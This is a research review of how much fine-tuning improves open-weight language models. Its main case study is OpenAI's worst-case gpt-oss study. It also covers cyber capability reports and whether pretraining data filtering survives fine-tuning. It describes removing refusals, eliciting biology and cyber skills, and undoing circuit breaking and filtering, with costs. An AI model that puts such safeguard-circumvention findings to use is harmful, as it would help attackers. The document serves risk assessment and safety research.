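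Larger models didn't consistently gain more over their starting points. In the Qwen2.5 family, the preference gain was about 13 percentage points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest, which needed about 20 times as much compute. In the newer Qwen3 family, the 8-billion-parameter model ended slightly below where it started. Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 0.6B had the clearest factual gains and were the only two models to finish above their starting scores on HealthBench, a set of health conversations marked against criteria written by doctors. Overall, Qwen3 scores changed less than Qwen2.5 scores, perhaps because the newer models started with more knowledge.

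An earlier study by the same group, *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, April 2026), included a larger model. The group trained three released models on two passes through a similar German medical collection, or about 20 to 25 billion tokens. The scores are averages over four German medical tests.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
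| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1% | 65.3% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9% | 74.9% |

The adapted Qwen model closed about half of its original gap with the unadapted 24-billion-parameter model. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4.1-mini, its win rate against that model rose from 9% to 31%, though the larger model was still clearly better. Adapting the 24-billion-parameter model raised its test scores by only 3 points, and the judge preferred the original version. The researchers suspect that their method of blending parameters suits large models less well, so these results aren't clear evidence that large models have less to gain.

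The adapted Mistral 7B gained 7 points on a multiple-choice test, but it also mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, compared with 12 for the original. The test scores didn't reflect this fault, which is serious enough that few hospitals would accept it for the higher score.

As a control in the April study, Doll and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 7B on the same amount of randomly chosen German web text. Less than 1% of those documents were medical, yet the model's score rose by 3.9 points after blending, compared with 6.2 points for the medical text. More than half of the gain from the medical text may therefore have come from extra training in German. The margins of error are wide, though, and the true share could be quite different.

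According to Doll and colleagues, Malaquias Junior and colleagues found a clearer benefit from size in 2025, when they trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on Portuguese legal, medical and accounting texts. They had expected larger models to benefit less, but the advantage of specialising grew with size. They measured how well the models predicted the answers to exam questions, which may detect improvements too small to change a test score. On present evidence, the size of the base model is a good guide to how well the fine-tuned model will do, but not to how much the fine-tune added.

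### Expressing a gain as extra training compute

A point on a medical exam isn't comparable with a point on a coding test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C.
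2. Add the enhancement, such as a fine-tune or a tool, and measure the score again.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that would reach the higher score without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If a fine-tuned model does as well as an ordinary model trained with five times as much compute, the gain is 5. An enhancement that does nothing has a gain of 1.

Davidson and colleagues took their data from published papers, so they could often give only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20-fold. Toolformer showed no significant improvement on translation.

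Other estimates are based on the assumption that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. For example, one method of checking mathematical solutions raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, while using 200 times as much pretraining compute without the method raised it by 20 points. The method's gain was therefore equivalent to increasing pretraining compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

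They found that most of the enhancements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. However, the list includes prompts, search tools and programs that choose among many answers, and some of these make the model far more expensive to run. The entries that are purely fine-tuning give a less uniform picture:

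| Fine-tune | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost as a share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Programming puzzles that the model wrote and solved itself | more than 22 on programming puzzles | 0.04% |
| InstructGPT, trained on human examples and preferences | more than 3,900 for following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% |
| Orca, trained on the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | about 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% |
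| Minerva, trained on scientific papers | more than 67 on hard mathematics, about 5 on easier tests | 10% |

Minerva is the most similar to the medical and legal models described earlier, but its training was at least ten times too large to count as a small fine-tune. The compute counted for Orca excludes the compute used for its teacher models. InstructGPT's very large gain is in following instructions, which its training rewarded, and much of that gain comes from eliciting abilities the base model already had.

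### Why the estimates vary so much

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and say they don't have high confidence in any single estimate. The papers they used often picked tests on which the new technique did well. Many of the models weren't trained in the most efficient way for their compute, which can make a large comparison model perform worse than it could have and so inflate the estimated gain.

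The compute-equivalent gain also depends heavily on how much extra pretraining helps on the chosen test. Suppose a fine-tune raises a score by 10 points. If ten times more pretraining would raise it by 20 points, the gain is 10^(10/20), or about 3. If ten times more pretraining would add only 5 points, the gain is 10^(10/5), or 100, even though the fine-tune is equally useful in both cases. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of 1,700 for Minerva on one mathematics test in this way, and they describe some of their estimates of this kind as implausibly high.

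The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written for policymakers, summarises the review as showing that 16 enhancements improved models about as much as five times more pretraining would, for less than 1% of the compute. This is a reasonable warning that a released model can improve with little extra compute, which matters when setting safety margins in compute thresholds. But gains range from none to thousands of times, so it would be wrong to estimate a model's ability in medicine or biology after a small fine-tune by multiplying its training compute by five. Most of the older medical models only tied with their base models, which implies a gain close to 1.

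Two newer papers, neither of which measures fine-tuning, suggest that a single multiplier can't hold for models of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) redefines the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, because some improvements in training methods matter more at larger scales. But in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025), where models looked up passages from their own pretraining data while answering a broad knowledge test, the benefit fell as the models grew. For the largest model, it was equivalent to using 2.88 times the compute.

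The translation and summary experiments give a rough estimate of the gain from fine-tuning itself. Under the formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted for English–German translation, using ten times as many examples has the same effect as making the model 1.9 times larger (10^(0.15/0.52)). Pretraining the larger model on the same text takes 1.9 times as much compute, so the compute-equivalent gain is 1.9. The same calculation gives 2.6 for English–Chinese translation and 2.3 for news summaries. These figures are for enlarging an already substantial fine-tuning set, so they leave out the gain from the first examples.

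Fine-tuning data can help much more when it contains something rare in ordinary text. Davidson and colleagues give the example of WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that learned to use a web browser from recordings of people doing research with one. An eightfold increase in recordings improved its answers more than a 13-fold increase in model size.

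## How much dangerous capability can fine-tuning add to an open-weight language model?

The methods that improve a model's coding or medical knowledge could also make it more useful for carrying out a cyberattack or building a biological weapon. If the model is open-weight, its developer can't stop people from trying this and can't withdraw the model if they succeed. OpenAI ran the most detailed public test of this danger before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Fine-tuning raised the model's biology scores, mostly because the model stopped refusing and used web browsing, but it added almost nothing in cybersecurity. This is good evidence about one kind of training on one heavily trained model, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous open-weight models can become, because better base models keep arriving.

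### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Developers had usually checked an open-weight model for misuse by measuring how often it refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that refusal tests cover only the released version, which an attacker can retrain. So they tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety policy also tracks whether a model could speed up AI research, but they left this risk out because gpt-oss was far from the danger level and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

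They assumed a skilled attacker who had good training software, specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for chip time, but couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At $2 an hour, 1% of that training would cost $42,000, and $1 million would buy 24% of it, so the attacker could afford far more than a small fine-tune. The whole training run would cost $4.2 million, which is also a seven-figure sum, so the main obstacles to copying it are presumably expertise, data and the cost of failed attempts.

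These figures describe the attacker's resources, not OpenAI's spending. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's most effective in-house reinforcement learning methods, so a typical attacker with a small budget would probably have achieved less with the same approach.

The team started with a near-final version of the released model, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. They trained one version only to stop refusing requests, and gave others further training in biology or cybersecurity as well. They scored these versions separately, so a reader can see how much of a gain came from ending refusals. Most comparisons of fine-tuned models don't show this.

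OpenAI wanted to know whether any version of gpt-oss would reach the level its policy calls High, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat. It also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that it had judged to be below High. For the biology tests, it used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests.

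### Higher biology scores, but mostly not from new knowledge

OpenAI ran four biology tests of its own. The released model often refused to answer only on the first.

| Test | Task | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | about 20% | Above the experts, level with the open-weight rivals |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that people rarely write down | 80% | Below the experts, level with Kimi K2 |
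| ProtocolQA | Finding the error in a published lab procedure | 54% | Below the experts, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding the error in an unpublished lab procedure | 36.4% | Below the experts, clearly above the open-weight rivals |

The most striking rise was on the long-answer questions, where the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer. According to Wallace and colleagues, most of the biology model's improvement came from ending refusals and from the browsing tool. Ending refusals is elicitation, but browsing is harder to classify because it supplies facts the model lacks. OpenAI had already taught the original gpt-oss to browse, though, so much of the gain from browsing was available to anyone who connected the released model to the web.

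The fine-tuned model did worst at debugging lab procedures, even though the team had added training data for that skill. It scored below the median expert's 42% on ProtocolQA. This is somewhat reassuring because a novice would need this kind of help when an experiment failed.

The expert scores were calculated in different ways, however. The 80% on Tacit Knowledge is what the experts' most common answers would score, while the 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench is the 80th percentile of individual experts. OpenAI reports that the 80th-percentile expert scored 63% on Tacit Knowledge and that every model it tested beat this. So gpt-oss did better than most individual experts on Tacit Knowledge, and fell short only of the score for the experts' most common answers.

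The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three tests. In the model card, which used the final release version, o3 scored higher on Tacit Knowledge too. The two versions are nearly identical, so the one-point lead is probably not meaningful.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests, which covered work with particular pathogens, standard laboratory methods, virology troubleshooting and questions that only a few specialists could answer. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The comparison with DeepSeek is less certain because of the browsing software used with it. In a wider assessment that included manual testing, SecureBio rated the fine-tuned model below o3 in reliability and depth.

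The team also had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer, but this didn't raise its score. It should have if the model had known the answers but given them inconsistently.

### Half the biology data

When OpenAI pretrained gpt-oss, it filtered out hazardous material and also cut the amount of data it used from several biology datasets by about half. If the reduction had weakened the model's knowledge of biology, an attacker might easily improve it by training on the missing data. To check, Wallace and colleagues removed refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that performs about as well on general tests and was trained on the full amount of biology data. The two models scored similarly in biology as well.

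Halving the biology data therefore seems to have reduced capability very little, so it gave little protection and left little for an attacker to restore. This is plausible because much of biology is repeated many times in a large collection of text, and a model can learn it from half the copies. But the two models compared were built separately and may differ in many other ways. A proper test would train the same model twice, once with all the biology data and once with half of it. Removing all hazardous material could also have a much larger effect than halving general biology.

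### Almost no gain in cybersecurity

The main cybersecurity test used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a deliberately vulnerable program or system and retrieve hidden text. OpenAI trained the model on 264 public challenges, mostly at high-school and college level, and kept professional-level challenges for the test. A model's score was the share of challenges it solved within 12 attempts (pass@12).

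Training seemed to raise the score on professional challenges slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error. The fine-tuned model was still 3 percentage points below o3.

A second test used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. In the hardest one, it must exploit several weaknesses in an online shop and move from machine to machine. No model completed any of the five without hints. The paper implies that models sometimes succeeded with hints, but the model card reports that none did.

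Browsing and the removal of refusals had helped in biology but added little in cybersecurity, which partly explains these results. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts, and it found something helpful in only 4%.

The team then tried training gpt-oss on successful solutions from an internal predecessor of o3, a form of distillation, and having the model propose several next steps and choose among them. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

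They also estimated what an attacker could gain by simply trying more often. The usual formula for pass@k treats every attempt as independent, but a model that misunderstands a challenge tends to fail it the same way each time. So they used

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success on one attempt. If α is 1, this is the ordinary formula. If α is less than 1, each extra attempt helps less. With α = 0.5, for example, 100 attempts are worth only 10 independent ones. From the fitted curve, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. They call the estimate naive, and it may be far off. But it suggests who could make use of the model. Someone looking for flaws in open-source code on their own computer can afford hundreds of failures, while someone attacking a live system risks detection each time.

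### Were general skills the limit?

Wallace and colleagues found that most of the model's failures had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, misread the limits of its tools, ignored hints and abandoned promising approaches. These are weaknesses in carrying out any long task. The researchers concluded that a model already trained extensively for such tasks had little to gain from more security exercises.

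This fits the coding results, where Cursor made Kimi much better at long software tasks but used several times as much compute as the original training. An attacker may also be able to improve a model's general skills, but only with a lot of compute.

The diagnosis isn't certain. A model that misjudges time limits in security challenges should, in principle, learn to judge them better from practice in the same environment. This one didn't, but perhaps only because 264 challenges were too few. It is also hard to tell from a failed attack what the model lacked. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a later study by the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that a model that stalls partway through a simulated attack may lack either security skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

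### What the experiment could have missed

Fine-tuning could add more danger to some open-weight models than these results suggest, because the training sets were small and patchy. The cybersecurity set, for example, had plenty of cryptography but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Such gaps matter because *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on stronger models' outputs helped mainly when the material was closely related to the target task.

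The choice of method probably mattered even more in biology. Reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach facts, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. They suggest that further pretraining, for example on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, might add more capability. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much existing skill training could bring out than of how much new knowledge it could add.

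The model's earlier training also left less room for improvement. A model with little or no post-training could gain much more from the same effort. This limits the result less than it might seem to, because an attacker would normally start with the best model available, and leading open-weight models now usually come with heavy post-training.

The experiment's simple tools could also have limited the model's performance. Other researchers have had better results with systems that track progress and hand parts of the job to helper models. Anyone can add such a system without fine-tuning, though, so its absence means the experiment underestimated what an attacker could do overall, but not necessarily what the fine-tuning added.

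The cyber ranges had a different weakness. If every model scores zero, the test can't detect an improvement that falls short of completing the whole attack. Scoring each completed step would have been more informative, and AISI's later tests do this.

No one in the experiment used the model for work in a laboratory or on a real network. The tests are proxies for steps thought to hold attackers back, so a model could do well on all of them and still be of little use to a novice. It could also do poorly and still be useful to someone who needed help with only one step.

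### Who checked the work?

OpenAI designed and ran the experiment, and used it in deciding whether to release its own product. It did ask outside reviewers, including SecureBio and METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models), to look at the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

METR (2025) contributed 17 of the 22 and influenced the biology tests. It noted that o3 had beaten the experts on three of OpenAI's four biology measures, so the fourth, ProtocolQA, might decide whether a model counted as High. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated how well models did. OpenAI corrected it and, at METR's suggestion, trained gpt-oss on material closer to the test.

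But the review was narrow. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR didn't assess whether releasing the model was a good idea. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval of its published account. METR says it didn't change its conclusions, though it removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request.

METR also couldn't find out what score would have been too high. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't share them or the reasoning behind them. The scores may well be accurate, and the comparison with o3 is useful, but this is a serious gap because outsiders can't check whether the scores support the conclusion that gpt-oss stayed below High.

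METR gives an example of a danger outside the review's scope. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss on a large scale for legitimate research and publish the resulting model, which an attacker could then train further. The attacker would need much less than a seven-figure budget, because the start-up would already have paid for the expensive part of the training.

### Many small steps

Wallace and colleagues also estimated marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond that of models people can already download. They judged it small. On most of the biology tests, some existing open-weight model scored close to gpt-oss.

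The researchers hadn't fine-tuned rival models such as DeepSeek and Kimi or given them the same tools as gpt-oss. This makes the experiment a poor guide to the worst those models could do, but it strengthens the claim that gpt-oss adds little marginal risk. A rival that does nearly as well without fine-tuning might do better with it, and gpt-oss would then add even less risk.

A sensible argument for judging releases this way is that holding back a model protects nobody if an attacker can download an equally good one from someone else. But if every developer follows the same rule, small increases can add up to a dangerous level of capability. Suppose open-weight models become seriously dangerous at a score of 60 on some test, and the best one now scores 40. If each new release scores three points more than the last, the seventh will score 61, even though no developer added much.

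Wallace and colleagues give this warning themselves, and say developers should also consider absolute risk, meaning how dangerous a model is regardless of what else is available. The comparison shifted quickly during their own study. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while the work was under way, and their scores supported the conclusion that gpt-oss was no great advance. If OpenAI had finished a little earlier, the same model would have looked like a bigger advance.

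### Tests of newer models

OpenAI relied on this result again when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss that sort content according to a written policy. It decided that the worst-case estimate covered these models too, because their training included no extra biology or cybersecurity data. This is reasonable as long as the original estimate was close to the worst case.

The closest counterpart from 2026 is Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which describes the assessment of the company's open-weight model Inkling. The assessment included internal tests, outside tests by four organisations and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the worst the model could do. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It accepts that matching existing models isn't enough to make a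 release safe, and says it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use. But its conclusion is about marginal risk, and the models it used for comparison were a year newer than those in OpenAI's study.

Most other recent tests examine models as their developers released them, as with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any open-weight model at its release, though well below those of the best closed American models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks it was given.

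A fine-tune that removed refusals would have added nothing on those tasks. By OpenAI's measure, GLM-5.2 might therefore show a smaller gain from malicious fine-tuning than gpt-oss did, even though it is more dangerous to begin with. A small gain is reassuring only if the starting model is safe.

Open-weight models have also become much more capable in absolute terms. AISI's main simulated company network requires a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until the eleventh step, then stalled. A full-length attempt cost roughly $46. The network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target. gpt-oss attempted a different simulated network, so its results aren't directly comparable with GLM-5.2's.

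The successor, GLM-5.3, can exploit real software. When Firefox's developers fix a flaw, the repaired code can become public before users receive the update. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

### Fine-tune now, or wait?

Attackers who want a more capable model can also wait for someone to publish one. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compares open-weight and closed models on a cybersecurity index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171.

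The highest score among these closed models rose by 14 points from March to October, or about two points a month. If open-weight models stay the same distance behind, an attacker who waits half a year will be able to download a model that scores about 12 points higher. A fine-tune that adds four points on this index would let an attacker reach a given score about two months sooner. These figures are rough because some of the scores come from only a few tests.

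OpenAI kept its fine-tuned models private, so Epoch can't place them on the index. But OpenAI's specialised training still left gpt-oss behind o3 in cybersecurity, and o3 had come out less than four months earlier. The training therefore seems to have added less capability than waiting four months would have. In biology, it brought gpt-oss roughly level with o3 on the outside tests, though mostly because the model could browse and no longer refused.

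Open-weight models may be taking less time to match closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the real gap could be slightly smaller. AISI and Epoch use different tests, so the difference between their estimates isn't evidence that the gap grew again in the autumn.

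One comparison suggests that fine-tuning might add more capability to current models than it did to gpt-oss. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the gap in general ability at four months, shorter than its later estimate for cybersecurity. If open-weight models are further behind in security than in general ability, their developers may have left some security ability untrained, and a specialised fine-tune could supply part of it. That would go against the diagnosis for gpt-oss. However, Epoch measured the two gaps five months apart with different sets of tests, so this is only a possibility. Repeating OpenAI's experiment on a model like GLM-5.3, with much more varied security data, would be a good test.

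Waiting for a newer model depends on companies continuing to publish strong ones, and it gives defenders the same time to fix their systems. An attacker with a specific target may not want to wait. Fine-tuning could help more with a narrow task than with a broad index, as it did for Bridgewater's documents. People who wait can still fine-tune the newer model.

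## If hazardous material is left out of pretraining, can fine-tuning put it back?

If a small fine-tune mostly brings out capabilities a base model already has, a developer could make an open-weight model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its pretraining data, which is called pretraining data filtering. An attacker's fine-tune would then have to teach the subject from the beginning. OpenAI halved the general biology data for gpt-oss, but that left too much of the subject in to test this idea.

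In experiments that removed a subject more thoroughly, filtering withstood fine-tuning better than safeguards added later. But an attacker with the right data could probably reverse much of the filtering's effect with less than $100 of computing. Estimates of how much training this takes vary widely, partly because the studies measure different things. No study shows that a model fine-tuned this way could design a weapon.

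### Training models without dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained language models from scratch with and without documents related to biological threats. Another AI model listed the technical terms in about 24,000 such documents, and the researchers marked any pretraining document that contained at least two of them. Their strong filter removed every marked document, which was 8.4% of the total in the main part of pretraining. A weaker version, used during the last 50 billion tokens, kept marked documents that a small classifier judged harmless. The classifier was trained partly on expert-labelled examples, and using it cut the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering used less than 1% of the total training compute.

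All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. To reach that total, the filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice. The models are therefore more closely matched than in most comparisons in this field, where the filtered model usually has no unfiltered counterpart.

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test. The unfiltered model scored only about 50%, so the score revealed little about the model's knowledge. The team used two stricter versions. One left out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other gave the model each question without the options and checked which answer it assigned the highest probability.

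Without the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. With the options, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models that had undergone circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Filtering did not lower overall performance on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension outside biology.

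### How much fine-tuning the filter withstood

The team then fine-tuned the models on biology papers like those they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Several safeguards of that kind failed when other researchers retested them, often within a few hundred steps.

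Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to make circuit breaking stop working, but it didn't change the filtered models' biology scores. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model for its own business could therefore disable circuit breaking by accident, but it probably wouldn't undo the effects of filtering.

The 305 million tokens amount to about 0.06% of the models' pretraining, well within the limit for a small fine-tune. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat this as the most training an attacker would need to restore the lost performance, and estimate that one such run costs about $50.

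O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 fine-tuning steps could run thousands more. They think good data may be the bigger obstacle. WMDP's datasets and test questions cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material might be harder to collect. Their argument is plausible, but the figure includes the cost of writing the test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need.

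It is also unclear why the filtered models relearned more slowly. In short tests on the released models, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found that missing information may not be the only reason (*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*).

### Facts supplied in the prompt

Filtered models lacked certain facts but could still use them when a prompt supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues used an AI model to help write 1,000 more questions, each meant to be hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who had just read the summary of a particular paper. When the prompt included that summary, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so filtering and circuit breaking work better together than either does alone. But no combination withstood both fine-tuning and a prompt that included the summary.

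A filtered model with web search may therefore be nearly as useful as an unfiltered one when the answer is easy to find. Similarly, in the medical results, research summaries improved a general model's answers more than medical training did. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could simply read it. That is a fair point when the task needs a single fact, but a weaker one when it requires understanding and combining dozens of papers.

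Filtering also seems better suited to facts than to general behaviour. When other researchers removed abusive text from pretraining, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns a precise scientific fact from a few documents but can pick up a tendency such as rudeness from almost anywhere.

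### Removing medicine as a harmless test

Two other groups removed medical text instead of weapons-related biology, since even small models can learn some medicine and the experiments pose little danger. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them.

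The largest phrase-filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting compute about 30-fold. Both effects grew with model size. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams.

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. They compared filtering with unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose a subject. For the largest models, undoing phrase removal took 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing unlearning, while undoing document removal took 1.5 times as much. The advantage from removing documents was far smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, which also removed whole documents.

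Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that document filtering was even easier to undo by this measure. They removed the most medical fifth of the pretraining text. A filtered model with about 1 billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about the length of a novel, to predict unseen papers as well as an otherwise identical unfiltered model. At the chip speeds that Maiwald and colleagues assume, one chip could do that training in about two seconds.

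Some of this recovery was probably stylistic, since the models in the German medical experiments also seemed to learn the style of medical writing before most of the facts.

Glarou and Jaggi also tried to strengthen the filter. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical text. This raised the fine-tuning needed from 100,000 tokens to 2.1 million in the largest model. The advantage over filtering alone grew from threefold in their smallest model to 20-fold in their largest, so the method might work even better at commercial scale. But 2.1 million tokens is only 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining.

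All these methods depend on finding the material to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes labelling huge datasets accurately as a critical problem, and proposes confining knowledge of a subject to certain parameters during training so that the developer can remove those parameters afterwards.

### Models trained on DNA and proteins

Evo 2 is an open-weight model that learned to predict DNA sequences one letter at a time. To keep it from helping anyone design human viruses, its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells.

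Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that fine-tuning can quickly close part of this gap. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on some of the excluded viruses and tested it on close relatives they had held back. Within 50 steps, which took less than one hour on one chip, the model's prediction error on the relatives fell to about the same level as its error on the harmless sequences in its original training data.

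The improvement carried over poorly to more distant relatives. In one test, the error fell by about 20% after 1,000 steps but stayed above the normal level. In another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

Wei and colleagues also tested how well the model predicted the effects of mutations. Fine-tuning for about 29 chip-hours raised the average correlation with laboratory measurements from 0.03 to 0.16, where 1 would be perfect. This was close to the score of a protein model trained without such a filter. But they got almost the same accuracy from the internal activity of the original Evo 2, without fine-tuning. The filtered model apparently already had much of this information, so most of the gain came from eliciting it. Wei and colleagues describe the correlation as modest and say the model isn't readily usable for harm.

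A separate study found only partial recovery. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned the same version of Evo 2 and reported its perplexity, which is

perplexity = e^loss

where the loss is averaged over letters. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. DNA has four letters, so pure guessing gives a perplexity of 4.

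| Model | Perplexity on held-out viruses |
|---|---|
| Pure guessing | 4.00 |
| Original Evo 2 | 3.83 |
| Fine-tuned on harmless viruses | 3.73 |
| Fine-tuned on harmful viruses | 3.55 |

The last two models didn't differ significantly, though with only 12 held-out sequences the test could easily have missed a real difference. Perplexity on the training sequences fell to 2.16, so most of what the model learned seems to have been specific to those sequences.

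Black and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned model on a prediction that could be relevant to misuse, for a virus the model had never seen. The model scored 0.59, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A specialised tool scored 0.8, so someone who wanted this ability would have done better to use the tool.

Neither study had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so neither could measure how much ability the filter had removed. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. Filtering hardly changed performance on other proteins.

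Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80, even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could plausibly become a serious obstacle for much larger models. Glarou and Jaggi's medical experiments give less reason to expect this, because when they used filtering alone, the number of tokens needed for recovery fell slightly as their models grew.

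### Low prediction error doesn't show an ability to design

The fine-tuning studies of Evo 2 tested prediction, not whether the model could produce a working virus, which can be a very different ability. *ViroBench* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 66 models of genetic sequences and found that models with low prediction error didn't reliably generate biologically valid sequences. A sequence can have the right statistical patterns almost everywhere and still fail because of one fault.

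Black and colleagues also point out that a model with high average error might be more worrying than a better predictor if it occasionally produced something new that worked. Someone seeking to do harm can tolerate many failures. Prediction error, high or low, is therefore a weak guide to how dangerous a model is, but it is a convenient way to check whether training has changed the model.

### Why did filtering seem to last longer in *Deep Ignorance*?

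Two papers on filtering disagree more in their conclusions than in their results. O'Brien and colleagues present filtering as the most durable protection yet tested, while Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it isn't durable.

| Study | Removed material | Test | Result | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Hazardous biology text | Answering questions | Outlasted other safeguards over 305 million tokens | 0.06% |
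| Glarou and Jaggi | Medical text | Prediction error | Full recovery after 0.1 million tokens | 0.0005% |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | Prediction error | Full recovery after roughly 0.8 to 1.4 billion tokens | 0.2 to 0.5% |

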